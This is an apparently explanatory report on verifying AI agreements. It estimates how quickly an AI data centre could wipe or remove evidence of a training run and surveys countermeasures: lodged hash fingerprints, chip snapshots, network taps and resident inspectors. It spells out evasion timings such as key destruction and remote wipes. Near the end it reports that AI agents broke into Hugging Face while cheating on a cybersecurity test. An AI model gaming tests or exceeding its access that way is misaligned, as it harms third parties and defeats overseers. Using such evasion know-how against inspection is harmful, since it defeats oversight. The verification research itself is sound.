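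Delay therefore helps mainly to protect secrets that people can move or cover, such as papers, screens and small devices, which are also the easiest kinds of evidence to remove. Inspectors waiting outside cannot tell whether a state is using an extra hour to lock away a codebook or to burn an incriminating order.

### Deadlines compared with removal times

The table assumes that each state obeys the rule. The removal times are upper limits, because Iraq and Iran may have finished well before anyone checked. Papers are at risk under every rule that gives notice, even if the notice is only two hours, while demolition requires a longer delay.

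| Rule | Status and use | Access time if the state complies | What Iraq or Iran removed in that time or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolutions on Iraq | Ended in 2007; in regular use until 1998 and again in 2002 and 2003 | None once inspectors arrive | Nothing if Iraq complied; it burned papers during a 50-minute breach |
| Additional Protocol, during an inspection of a nuclear site | In force and in use; Iran stopped applying it in 2021 | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases | Papers, in 50 minutes |
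| Additional Protocol, elsewhere | As above | 24 hours, often after earlier questions | Papers, in 50 minutes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | In force; never used | 39 hours at most declared plants; up to 120 hours elsewhere | Papers; calutrons driven away by lorry, in about five days |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Not in force | About six days, plus travel to the area | As for the chemical convention |
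| Iran deal | No longer applied; never used in full | 24 days, after earlier questions | Containers from the Haidar farm, in ten days; probably a ministry archive, in 23 |
| Iran deal, with its dispute process | As above | 54 days to reach the Security Council, with no guarantee of entry | Containers at Turquzabad, in about a month; small buildings at Parchin, in 46 days |
| Voluntary access to Parchin, 2012 to 2015 | No deadline | Almost 44 months | Old walls, roofs, roads and soil |

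## How quickly could the evidence at an AI data centre be erased or removed?

The Additional Protocol allows two hours' notice, more than twice the time Iraq had for burning papers in Baghdad in 1997. An AI company that encrypts its files could make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the keys. Without encryption, it would need minutes to overwrite a large model and about a day to overwrite a full hard disk. Removing the chips would probably take several days to several weeks. No search of an AI data centre by arms inspectors has been reported, so these estimates are based on storage standards, hardware specifications and cases in which authorities searched ordinary companies.

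### What inspectors would look for

Suppose an agreement limits how large a model a company may train, or how much computation it may spend on training one. Inspectors at a data centre would want to see:

- training logs, which record the progress of a run step by step, including how many chips took part
- job schedules, which list who ran which program, on which machines and for how long
- data sets, the text, images or other material from which the model learned
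- model weights, whose number gives the size of the model directly
- the chips, which set an upper limit on what the site could have computed
- records of power and network use, which show when the machines were busy and how much data entered or left the building

Much of this evidence overlaps. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations in a training run from the weights and the data alone:

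Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A model with a trillion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. Inspectors could make a cruder estimate from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Erasing the logs alone would therefore do little to hide a run, and an operator would have to erase or remove most of the evidence listed.

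### Deletion, overwriting and cryptographic erase

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, publishes a guideline for organisations that want to dispose of storage devices without leaking what is on them. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, use "sanitization" in much the same sense as arms inspectors do. They define it as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Their draft of July 2025 distinguishes three levels:

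- Clearing a device defeats simple attempts to recover data through its normal connection.
- Purging defeats even an advanced laboratory but can leave the device usable.
- Destroying also defeats a laboratory, and nobody can store data on the device again.

The final version followed in September. It leaves most technical details to other standards but gives fuller advice on cryptographic erase, according to NIST (2025).

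How thoroughly an operator needs to erase its data depends on what the inspectors are allowed to do. If they can only look at screens for an afternoon, clearing the drives would probably be enough. If they can take drives to a laboratory, the operator would have to purge or destroy them.

Ordinary deletion usually meets none of the three levels. It removes the entry that records where a file is, but the contents stay on the disk until the computer overwrites them. Deletion takes seconds, but specialists can often reverse it.

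Overwriting replaces the contents with meaningless data. Organisations used to overwrite hard disks several times, in some cases 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection. Even a single pass takes a long time on a large disk. For one that holds 20 terabytes and writes 250 megabytes a second:

20 TB ÷ 250 MB/s = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

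Overwriting ten thousand such disks would take no longer than overwriting one, because they can all work at the same time. For the same reason, extra staff would not shorten the 22 hours. In 50 minutes, the length of the wait in Baghdad, each disk could overwrite less than 4% of its contents.

Data centres also use flash drives, which write much faster but are harder to overwrite completely, because they keep spare capacity and move data around to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, of which the user can reach only 900. Overwriting those 900 gigabytes could leave old data in the other 124, about 12% of the drive, where a laboratory might find it. But flash drives can also erase many blocks of memory at once, leaving nothing to recover. This takes from seconds to a few minutes, according to SNIA, a storage industry trade association.

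Cryptographic erase, which destroys only the key to encrypted data, is faster still. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that destroying a key typically takes "a fraction of a second". The time does not grow with the amount of data, because a 32-byte key can protect a whole disk. Some drives encrypt everything automatically, and the user cannot turn this off. An operator can therefore erase such drives quickly, even if it did not buy them with inspectors in mind.

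The method fails if the operator stored the data first and turned on encryption later, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup or with another organisation. Inspectors who took the drive away could also read the data if they later obtained the key, but they could not recover data that the operator had overwritten.

Physical destruction is slower for a large site because it takes longer the more devices there are. One machine shredding a disk every 30 seconds would need about 83 hours for 10,000 disks. Hasty damage is also unreliable. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable in a laboratory.

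### From seven minutes to a day

An operator that knows exactly where its files are can overwrite them without wiping whole disks. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. Twenty of the hard disks described above would write 5 gigabytes a second between them:

2,000 GB ÷ 5 GB/s = 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes

These are the finished weights. During training, companies also save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can resume a run after a fault. With a common training method, a checkpoint needs about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for this model. Overwriting one checkpoint on the same disks would take 47 minutes, and overwriting twenty would take almost 16 hours.

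Job schedules and the main log of a run are small. A million one-kilobyte entries take up one gigabyte, which a single disk could overwrite in four seconds. Detailed machine records can be much larger. If each of 100,000 chips reported 100 bytes about its condition every ten seconds for 60 days, the records would total about 5.2 terabytes. Overwriting them would take 17 minutes, longer than overwriting the finished weights.

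A text data set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes and would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to overwrite. Video could take up far more space, but it would also fill more disks, which could be overwritten in parallel. Even if every disk were full, overwriting them all would take no more than about 22 hours.

Overwriting selected files is quicker but less certain. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend sanitizing a whole device where possible, because pieces of a file can end up outside the area the user meant to erase. An operator could overwrite the selected files in seven minutes without knowing whether fragments of the model remained.

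On these assumptions, the operator could overwrite the weights and the detailed logs during a 50-minute wait at the gate. Two hours would also be enough for a checkpoint, but not for the data set. Twenty-four hours would be enough to overwrite every disk in the building, with less than two hours to spare. If the operator had encrypted everything, it could make all of it unreadable almost as soon as the inspectors arrived.

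### What happened when authorities searched companies

These calculations leave out the time people need to notice a search and decide what to do. Searches of ordinary companies give some idea of how long that takes and how often people succeed in erasing or removing evidence.

On 7 March 2023 European Union competition inspectors began a four-day search at the French offices of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavourings. They were looking for evidence of a cartel. A senior employee learned that he was one of their targets and deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), inspectors found the deletion when they examined his work phone, and they restored "most or possibly all" of the relevant messages.

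The Commission fined IFF €15.9 million, or 0.15% of its turnover. The fine would have been twice as large if the company had not admitted the deletion immediately and helped to restore the messages. The legal maximum was 1%, about €106 million. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) explains that a fine for tampering has to be high enough that companies do not tamper to escape a larger penalty for the cartel itself. It also mentions a €2.5 million fine for Czech energy companies that had opened a blocked email account and diverted incoming messages during a search.

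The recovery at IFF should reassure inspectors only a little. One man had used the weakest form of erasure to remove messages from one phone, and the competitor might have had copies. Such cases also become public only when the erasure fails, so the Commission's list of fines cannot show how often people remove messages without leaving a trace.

The ride-hailing company Uber prepared for searches with a tool, code-named Ripley, that cut office computers off from the company's servers while officials were in the building. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that Uber had used this "kill switch" during raids in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Romania, Hungary and India.

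Leaked documents show how quickly Uber could cut off its office computers. In Paris in November 2014, the cut-off was complete 13 minutes after an executive first asked for it. In Amsterdam in April 2015, an assistant's screen went blank 20 minutes after a raid began, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. These times include calls to head office and the wait for a decision. Staff also gained time by asking officials to sit in a room without computers until a local lawyer arrived, much as Iraq made inspectors wait for a senior official. Eventually Uber began cutting access as soon as it thought a raid was imminent, so the computers could be useless before officials entered.

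Uber's Ripley tool locked data without deleting it, as a spokeswoman for Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, pointed out. Tax investigators in Montreal got nothing from their first search in May 2015, but Uber cooperated when they returned with a second warrant, the Associated Press reported in *Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US* (2018). Locking data does less harm than erasing it if the authorities can come back, but until they regain access they cannot check what happens on the servers.

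Uber said that it had shut machines down mainly to stop investigators from seeing more than they were entitled to see, and that other companies use similar software to protect lost laptops. A company has a fair claim to protect files that a warrant does not cover. But Brendan Newitt, a Dutch lawyer quoted by the Post, thought that a company may no longer cut off access to records once a search has begun and officials have made clear that they want copies of them.

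Uber controlled the tool from San Francisco and Denmark, partly to protect local staff from accusations of obstruction. The same arrangement at an AI data centre would defeat a freeze on movement at the site, like the one Iraq accepted, because a command can arrive over the network from another country. In the earlier notation, *F* would be zero for data, even if everyone at the site complied.

### Moving 100,000 chips

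Hardware takes far longer to remove than data, and an operator has little chance of moving it unseen. One widely used design, the GB200, puts 72 chips in a rack, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide from the company that makes it. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the weight of a rack as 1.36 tonnes. For a site with 100,000 chips:

100,000 chips ÷ 72 ≈ 1,390 racks

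1,390 racks × 1.36 tonnes ≈ 1,900 tonnes

1,900 tonnes ÷ 20 tonnes per lorry ≈ 95 lorries

The crew would need about 100 lorries if it kept the racks whole, because a lorry with a 20-tonne limit could carry only 14 racks.

Companies announce how fast they install such hardware but have little reason to say how fast they could remove it. The best-known case is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI opened with 100,000 chips in 2024. NVIDIA reported that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the entire system was set up in those 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. Colossus has 64 chips to a rack, so at that speed crews would have installed about 1,560 racks, or 82 a day. NVIDIA did not say in its announcement that every chip was in place when training began, so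 the real rate may have been lower.

The expansion of Colossus went more slowly. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that doubling the site to 200,000 chips took 92 days, which works out at about 17 racks a day. That period may have included building work as well as installation.

At these rates, a crew would take 17 to 82 days to remove all 1,390 racks. Removal should be faster than installation, because nobody has to test the connections or get the system running. At three times the faster rate, the job would take just under six days. A crew willing to break the chips could work faster still, but a state that meant to continue training would want them in working order.

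Some deadlines in existing agreements look much better against these figures. In the five days that the chemical convention allows before entry, a crew working at the faster installation rate would remove about 410 racks, or 30% of the site. With 24 hours' notice it would remove 6%. In the 24 days of the Iran deal it could remove everything at the faster rate, but only about 29% at the slower rate. A larger site would take longer unless it had more workers and loading bays.

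Lorries removing the hardware would be hard to hide, as Iraq found when inspectors chased the lorries carrying its calutrons. But data centres also ship racks in and out when they replace old equipment, so a satellite image of lorries at a loading bay would not prove a clean-up. Inspectors would need to know how much traffic the site normally had.

The building, the cooling plant and the electrical substation would stay behind. A GB200 rack draws 120 kilowatts, so 1,390 of them need about 167 megawatts, excluding cooling. Inspectors who found an empty hall with that much power and cooling could conclude that it had room for about 100,000 chips of this type. They could not tell from the substation whether anyone had installed the chips or what the chips had computed.

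### Why wiping can be enough

Work with uranium releases telltale particles, but a chip that trains a model gives off only heat, which carries no lasting record of the model. The chip's working memory is of the type Chandramouli and Hibbard call volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off.

Chips keep a few permanent details, such as a serial number and counts of memory faults, and they wear with use. These traces might show that a chip had been used heavily for months. But there is no known way to tell from a chip which model it trained or how large that model was. Someone may yet find a way, but inspectors could not rely on that.

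An operator can therefore erase the evidence and leave the machines where they are. At Turquzabad, by contrast, Iran removed the containers but left uranium in the soil. The data centre's operator would keep its chips and lose little working time, and it could start training again once it had reloaded its software.

A forgotten storage drive is the closest equivalent in a data centre to dust left in a crack. Each GB200 rack has 18 processor trays, each with slots for four small flash drives, so a site with 1,390 racks could contain about 100,000 of these drives in addition to its main storage. If the operator wiped 99.99% of them, ten would remain. Inspectors who examined 1,000 drives at random would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of picking at least one of the ten.

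In the earlier uranium example, inspectors would probably find a grain with 20 swipes after an equally thorough cleaning. A forgotten drive is much harder to find, and it might hold only a fragment of a model or nothing relevant. But if it held a readable log, inspectors could learn far more from it than from a grain of uranium, including the date of the run and the size of the model.

The wiping itself may also be visible. Inspectors would want to know why a drive was empty in a machine that had run for months, but there are many innocent explanations. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a data centre that wipes part of a drive when one customer leaves and another takes over the space. They advise organisations to document each sanitization and supply a sample certificate. An honest operator could show inspectors certificates going back years, though it would have written them itself. Wiping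 every drive within an hour of hearing about an inspection would be hard to explain as routine. Even then, as with the hard drives destroyed in Iraq in 2003, inspectors would learn that somebody had erased something but not what it was.

### Copies and records elsewhere

Companies make backups so that they don't lose a model that took months to train to a fire or a failed disk. If they offer the model to the public, they probably also run copies in several data centres, perhaps in several countries. These copies would survive a clean-up at one site, but the same company usually controls all of them over a network and could erase them in the same few minutes. Backups on tapes or disks in a storeroom are harder to erase at short notice, because somebody has to fetch them.

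Copying can be as fast as overwriting. A network link that carries 40 gigabits (5 gigabytes) a second could send the 2 terabytes of weights to another country in just under seven minutes, so an operator could save its model before wiping the originals. Staff who object to a clean-up could copy evidence just as quickly. The Uber documents, a collection of more than 124,000 records, came to 18.7 gigabytes, which would take less than four seconds to copy at that speed.

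Other organisations would have their own records. If a developer rents its computing, the owner of the data centre knows which customer used which machines. The chips' manufacturer knows how many it sold, and hauliers know where they delivered them. Network companies may have measured how much data left the building, though not what it contained. Users of a released model may have saved its answers, but an unreleased model would leave no such evidence.

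Power use is especially hard to conceal from the supplier. If the 1,390 racks ran at full load for 60 days, they would consume about 240 gigawatt-hours, and the grid operator would have measured it. That record could contradict a site operator's claim that the machines had stood idle. It would not show whether they were training a forbidden model or serving millions of customers, and it would be incomplete if the site had its own generators.

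The table gives removal times under the assumptions above. The times for destroying a key apply only if the operator encrypted the data from the start and destroys every copy of the key.

| Evidence | Destroying the key | Overwriting or removal | What could survive elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training log and job schedule, 1 GB | Seconds | 4 seconds | Records of the data centre's owner, if the developer rents |
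| Detailed machine records, 5.2 TB | Seconds | 17 minutes | The same |
| Finished weights, 2 TB | Seconds | Just under 7 minutes | Backups and copies that serve customers |
| One checkpoint, 14 TB | Seconds | 47 minutes | Backups |
| Text data set, 60 TB | Seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | Suppliers' copies and public web pages |
| Every hard disk, 20 TB each | Seconds | 22 hours | Tapes and disks in storage |
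| Power and network records at the site, 1 GB | Seconds | 4 seconds | Meter readings and traffic records of outside suppliers |
| 100,000 chips in 1,390 racks | Does not apply | 17 to 82 days at installation rates; perhaps 6 days | Sales and delivery records; satellite images of lorries |
| Substation, cooling plant and building | Does not apply | Probably weeks or months | Satellite images; building and grid records |

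Outside records are much better protection against a company than against a government. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) runs the local grid at Colossus, as the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes. xAI could not alter TVA's meter readings. But the United States government owns TVA, so if inspectors suspected the government of hiding a training run, they would be relying on it for the power records. The same is true wherever a state owns its grid or can give orders to its network companies. Records in another country, such as a foreign chip maker's sales figures, would be harder for that state to change, but they would show only what it had bought.

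## What would keep AI evidence intact until inspectors arrive?

An operator can destroy an encryption key in a fraction of a second, faster than any inspection agreement can give access. Even inspectors who arrive without notice need time to get from the gate to a computer. A shorter deadline for access therefore cannot save the digital evidence at an AI data centre. Someone has to secure the evidence before anyone asks to see it, either by keeping a copy out of the operator's reach or by making any later deletion or change detectable.

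### Fingerprints lodged in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same number. By giving inspectors this number, an operator commits itself to the file without revealing its contents.

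An operator can also link the fingerprints of successive records. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, calculates each one from the new record and the previous fingerprint together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Altering record 12 changes the fingerprint of every later record. An outside service periodically dates and seals a fingerprint for a whole batch of records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a similar log for AI systems that help judge grant applications.

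Suppose a data centre closes its training log at midnight each day and sends the linked fingerprint to an inspectorate abroad. At noon on day 40 it learns that inspectors are coming, and it deletes the whole log and every backup. The inspectorate holds 39 fingerprints, 1,248 bytes in all. With them, the inspectors can establish three things:

- The operator committed itself to a file on each of 39 days and can no longer produce any of them.
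- Any substitute log that the operator writes on day 40 is false, because it will not match.
- If an employee or a forgotten backup supplies a copy, the inspectors can confirm that it is the original, down to the last character.

The inspectors still cannot read the deleted log. The fingerprints would look equally random whether the site had spent the 39 days training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They also do not show whether someone deleted the log on purpose. If the operator wrote a false log from the start, it will match its fingerprints. The log for the morning of day 40 is unprotected too, because the operator had not yet lodged a fingerprint for it. Hourly fingerprints would cut that gap to an hour at most.

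Deleting only part of the log would reveal more. If the operator removed days 12 to 15, the inspectors could still check days 16 to 39, starting from the fingerprint lodged on day 15, and would know which four days to ask about.

### Copies with an outside holder

Only a copy preserves what a log contained. For most records, it would be easy to send copies out continuously. In the earlier example, the detailed machine records of 100,000 chips come to one megabyte a second, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 47 minutes to send over a very fast link, so an operator might send weights only occasionally.

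Deciding who holds the encryption key is harder. If the operator encrypts the copies and keeps the only key, it can make them unreadable by deleting the key from its own office. If the outside holder also has the key, it can read the operator's secrets and may leak them. Splitting the key between the holder and a third body would reduce both risks, but everyone would have to trust the third body as well.

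An outside holder of the logs also receives only what the operator chooses to send. To catch a log that was false from the start, inspectors need measurements the operator does not control.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed taking those measurements inside the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model.) A chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The firmware would also calculate a fingerprint of the copy, and either keep the fingerprint in memory that only the firmware can write to or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The fingerprints would then survive even if the operator wiped every drive in the building.

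The operator would have to keep a transcript of each training run, consisting of the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. An inspection would go as follows:

1. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering.
2. They collect the fingerprints, and the operator produces the weights and the transcript that belong to each one.
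3. Both sides take this material to a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both of them trust and that has no outside connection.
4. The cluster repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training to check that the transcript really leads to those weights.
5. The cluster reports whether the run kept to the rules, and the inspectors never see the model.

Sampling works because a large run uses many chips. Suppose half of a site's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Over 30 days, 95% of those in the run (1 − e⁻³) will have taken at least one. A chip picked at random from the site then has a 47.5% chance of holding evidence, and if inspectors pick four, the chance that at least one holds evidence is 92% (1 − 0.525⁴).

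Smaller training runs are harder to catch. Shavit estimated that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 60 samples a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month, and 771 for a run of about 10²⁵ operations.

Shavit presented firmware logging as a set of problems to solve. The same chips also run climate models and other non-AI work, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI work, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat the logging, so inspectors would have to rely on the tampering leaving visible damage.

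Faked transcripts are the most serious difficulty. Researchers have already fooled early versions of the test that reruns parts of the training. Shavit suggested that the operator submit a fingerprint of its data and settings before the run begins. The operator could not then tailor a false transcript to the snapshots, because it would not yet know which weights they would capture. But this is hard to apply to training methods that generate their data during the run.

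### Network taps, meters, cameras and seals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for evidence that does not depend on the AI chips. Their six layers of verification are security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so an operator that defeated one would still face the others. States could fit existing data centres with some kinds of taps and sensors that both sides had examined.

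*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a tap on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The tap calculates fingerprints of all the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors. A passive glass splitter copies that signal to the operator, who can check that nothing else is leaking out. The operator keeps the original traffic, and inspectors can later demand the data behind any fingerprint.

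If the operator has falsified or lost a share *p* of the records, *k* random demands will expose this with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 demands, inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting a problem affecting one record in a thousand. The number of demands needed does not grow with total traffic, so checking remains practical even at a very large site.

The tap would catch the results of secret work when they left the building, but it would not directly reveal work that stayed inside. It also works only if the building has no other cable or radio link, which someone would have to check separately.

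Power meters are simpler and would cover work inside the building. Like the grid operator's records, they could disprove a claim that the machines had stood idle. A data centre operator that declared a real but smaller job would be harder to catch. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the electricity and time the chips used with what the declared work should have needed. Nobody can yet make that comparison precisely enough for all kinds of AI work, so an operator might hide some training by claiming that the declared job was inefficient.

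Cameras and seals protect the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that lists tamper-proof cameras among its verification methods, and cites the IAEA's use of cameras and seals as a precedent. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. Under their treaty, states would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and update a register of the chips every 90 days. They would also have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and could not destroy even broken ones without supervision.

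With such a register, removing chips without approval would itself be a breach, so inspectors who found an empty hall would not have to prove what the missing chips had computed. Cameras would help to show when the chips were removed. But cameras and seals would not stop a technician in another country from deleting the files.

### Resident inspectors and a freeze on data

The draft treaty also allows for inspectors who stay on the site. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants. A resident inspector would not have to wait at the gate and would notice a crew removing drives. To stop a remote deletion, the inspector would need some control over the computers. For example, the storage system could require the inspector's approval before deleting protected files. This would intrude significantly on how a company runs its business,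 and a faulty approval system could stop legitimate work.

Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections for sites that inspectors suspect but do not already monitor. The state would have to admit the team within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts people and their private cars from such inspections. The proposed checks could catch someone leaving with a storage drive, but not a file sent over the network.

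The 24-hour deadline starts only when the treaty's executive council calls for the inspection, and the council decides by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres, which is a larger weakness than the length of the deadline.

A freeze at a data centre would have to cover deletion, changes of encryption keys and remote logins, as well as the movement of people and vehicles. Iraq's promise to freeze movement failed because nobody outside the building could enforce it. A freeze on data would fail too if it relied on staff to obey an order. It would work better if the storage system kept every protected file for a fixed period by default, because nobody would have to act when a request arrived.

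### When missing records count against the operator

An operator can still destroy records under most of these schemes, so an agreement has to specify the consequences. Shavit compares the situation to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural breach, and that inspectors could also presume it hid a more serious violation.

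The presumption needs care after Iraq, where the missing records of 1991 led analysts to believe in weapons that no longer existed. How much a loss should raise suspicion depends on how often honest operators lose records. Suppose violators destroy their records half the time, while honest operators, who have backups and a clear duty to preserve records, lose theirs only 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a loss then multiplies the odds of guilt by 50, which raises a 5% probability of guilt to about 72%. If honest operators lose records 10% of the time, the same loss raises it only to about 21%. An inspectorate would therefore need data on how often honest operators lose records before it relied on the presumption.

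Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses: inspectors could ask for an explanation, examine the site more closely, demand more intrusive access and, in an extreme case, require the operator to switch off its chips during the investigation. Scher and colleagues would make switching off chips the general rule whenever inspectors cannot verify how they are being used. This is expensive for an honest operator that has had an accident, but nobody has to guess what the missing records contained. It also removes much of the benefit of destroying records, since the operator cannot continue the suspected work on those chips.

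### What exists and what is still a design

Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate, think it would take two to five years to develop chip features good enough to monitor a state that is secretly cheating.

Ordinary inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a finding that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

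| Measure | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lodged fingerprints | Hash functions; public logs of website security certificates | A treaty duty to lodge them, and a list of files to cover |
| Outside copies | Commercial backup services | A holder that rival states both trust |
| Weight snapshots | Design only | Suitable firmware and a reliable test for faked transcripts |
| Network fingerprints | A software simulation at about 39 megabits a second | A working device for links of 100 gigabits a second |
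| Power measurements | Ordinary electricity meters | Precise estimates of what declared AI work should use |
| Cameras and seals | More than 1,400 IAEA cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites | Rules and equipment for data centres |
| Resident inspectors | American nuclear plants; outside evaluators at one AI company | Treaty inspectors at data centres |
| Freeze on data | Storage that blocks deletion for a set period | A duty to use it, and a way to check its settings |

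### What outsiders can see today

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation on matters such as the computation used for training. The European Commission can demand documents and information from these developers. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

These powers help the Commission judge a model that is on the market. But the developer writes the documentation, and a summary of a training run is much weaker evidence than the original logs. Unless someone outside the company holds a copy or a fingerprint of those logs, the Commission would struggle to tell whether the company had changed them.

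Access in the United States is mostly voluntary. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared the arrangement to regulators permanently stationing examiners in the largest banks.

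Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR could not use the rule of thumb given earlier to estimate how much computation a model needed.

Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this choice with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business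 with the companies they assess.

OpenAI was still "finalizing contracts" with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, such a dispute may discourage other employees from reporting that a log has disappeared.

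METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner has legal authority to inspect. METR's staff can read the records that exist on a given day and may notice if some disappear, but their access does not prevent Anthropic from deleting records.

Outsiders were able to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack in detail because the agents' messages had survived. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated, and in August METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

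OpenAI ran the agents, so it presumably held most of those records, and it chose to cooperate. Hugging Face would also have had traces of the break-in on its own servers, out of OpenAI's reach. A secret training run in breach of a treaty would have no victim with separate logs.

### Trade secrets, archives and undeclared sites

Companies object that inspectors could learn their trade secrets. They have reason to worry, because the information they most want to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

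Fingerprints and trusted clusters address much of this objection, since inspectors could receive a simple yes or no on whether a run kept to the rules. They help less when a test result is unclear, because inspectors would then have to ask for more detail. Baker and colleagues accept that a serious investigation might end with inspectors reading the company's code.

An archive of training data and users' questions would also attract thieves and spies. It might contain medical records or classified material, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest several precautions:

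- encrypting the archive and keeping it in the data owner's own country
- letting large customers store their own records
- deleting records after a short time, perhaps days, if checks find no discrepancy
- having inspectors choose fingerprints at random, so that the operator keeps only the records behind those

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing it with a large model, so cost is not a strong argument against an archive. Storing the data only briefly is a more difficult compromise, because it limits what a thief can steal but would leave inspectors without the data if a suspicion arose three months later. Keeping the fingerprints for years after the data is deleted would at least let inspectors check any copy that later came to light against them.

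Undeclared sites are the strongest objection, because a state could comply fully at its declared data centres and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory to address this. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, and governments may not be able to find all of them.

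Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100 chips, but that clusters of under 100 might be quite difficult to find. Their threshold of 16 chips takes this difficulty into account, because 16 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which their proposed treaty would ban training.

People may notice what satellites and chip registers miss. A large project needs hundreds of employees. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send staff to an office the inspectors control, where any of them could speak privately. Because many would go, a visit would not mark anyone out as an informant. If an employee brought a copy of a log from a declared site, inspectors could check it against the lodged fingerprints. A log from a secret site would have no fingerprint to match, so inspectors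 would have to find the site to confirm it.

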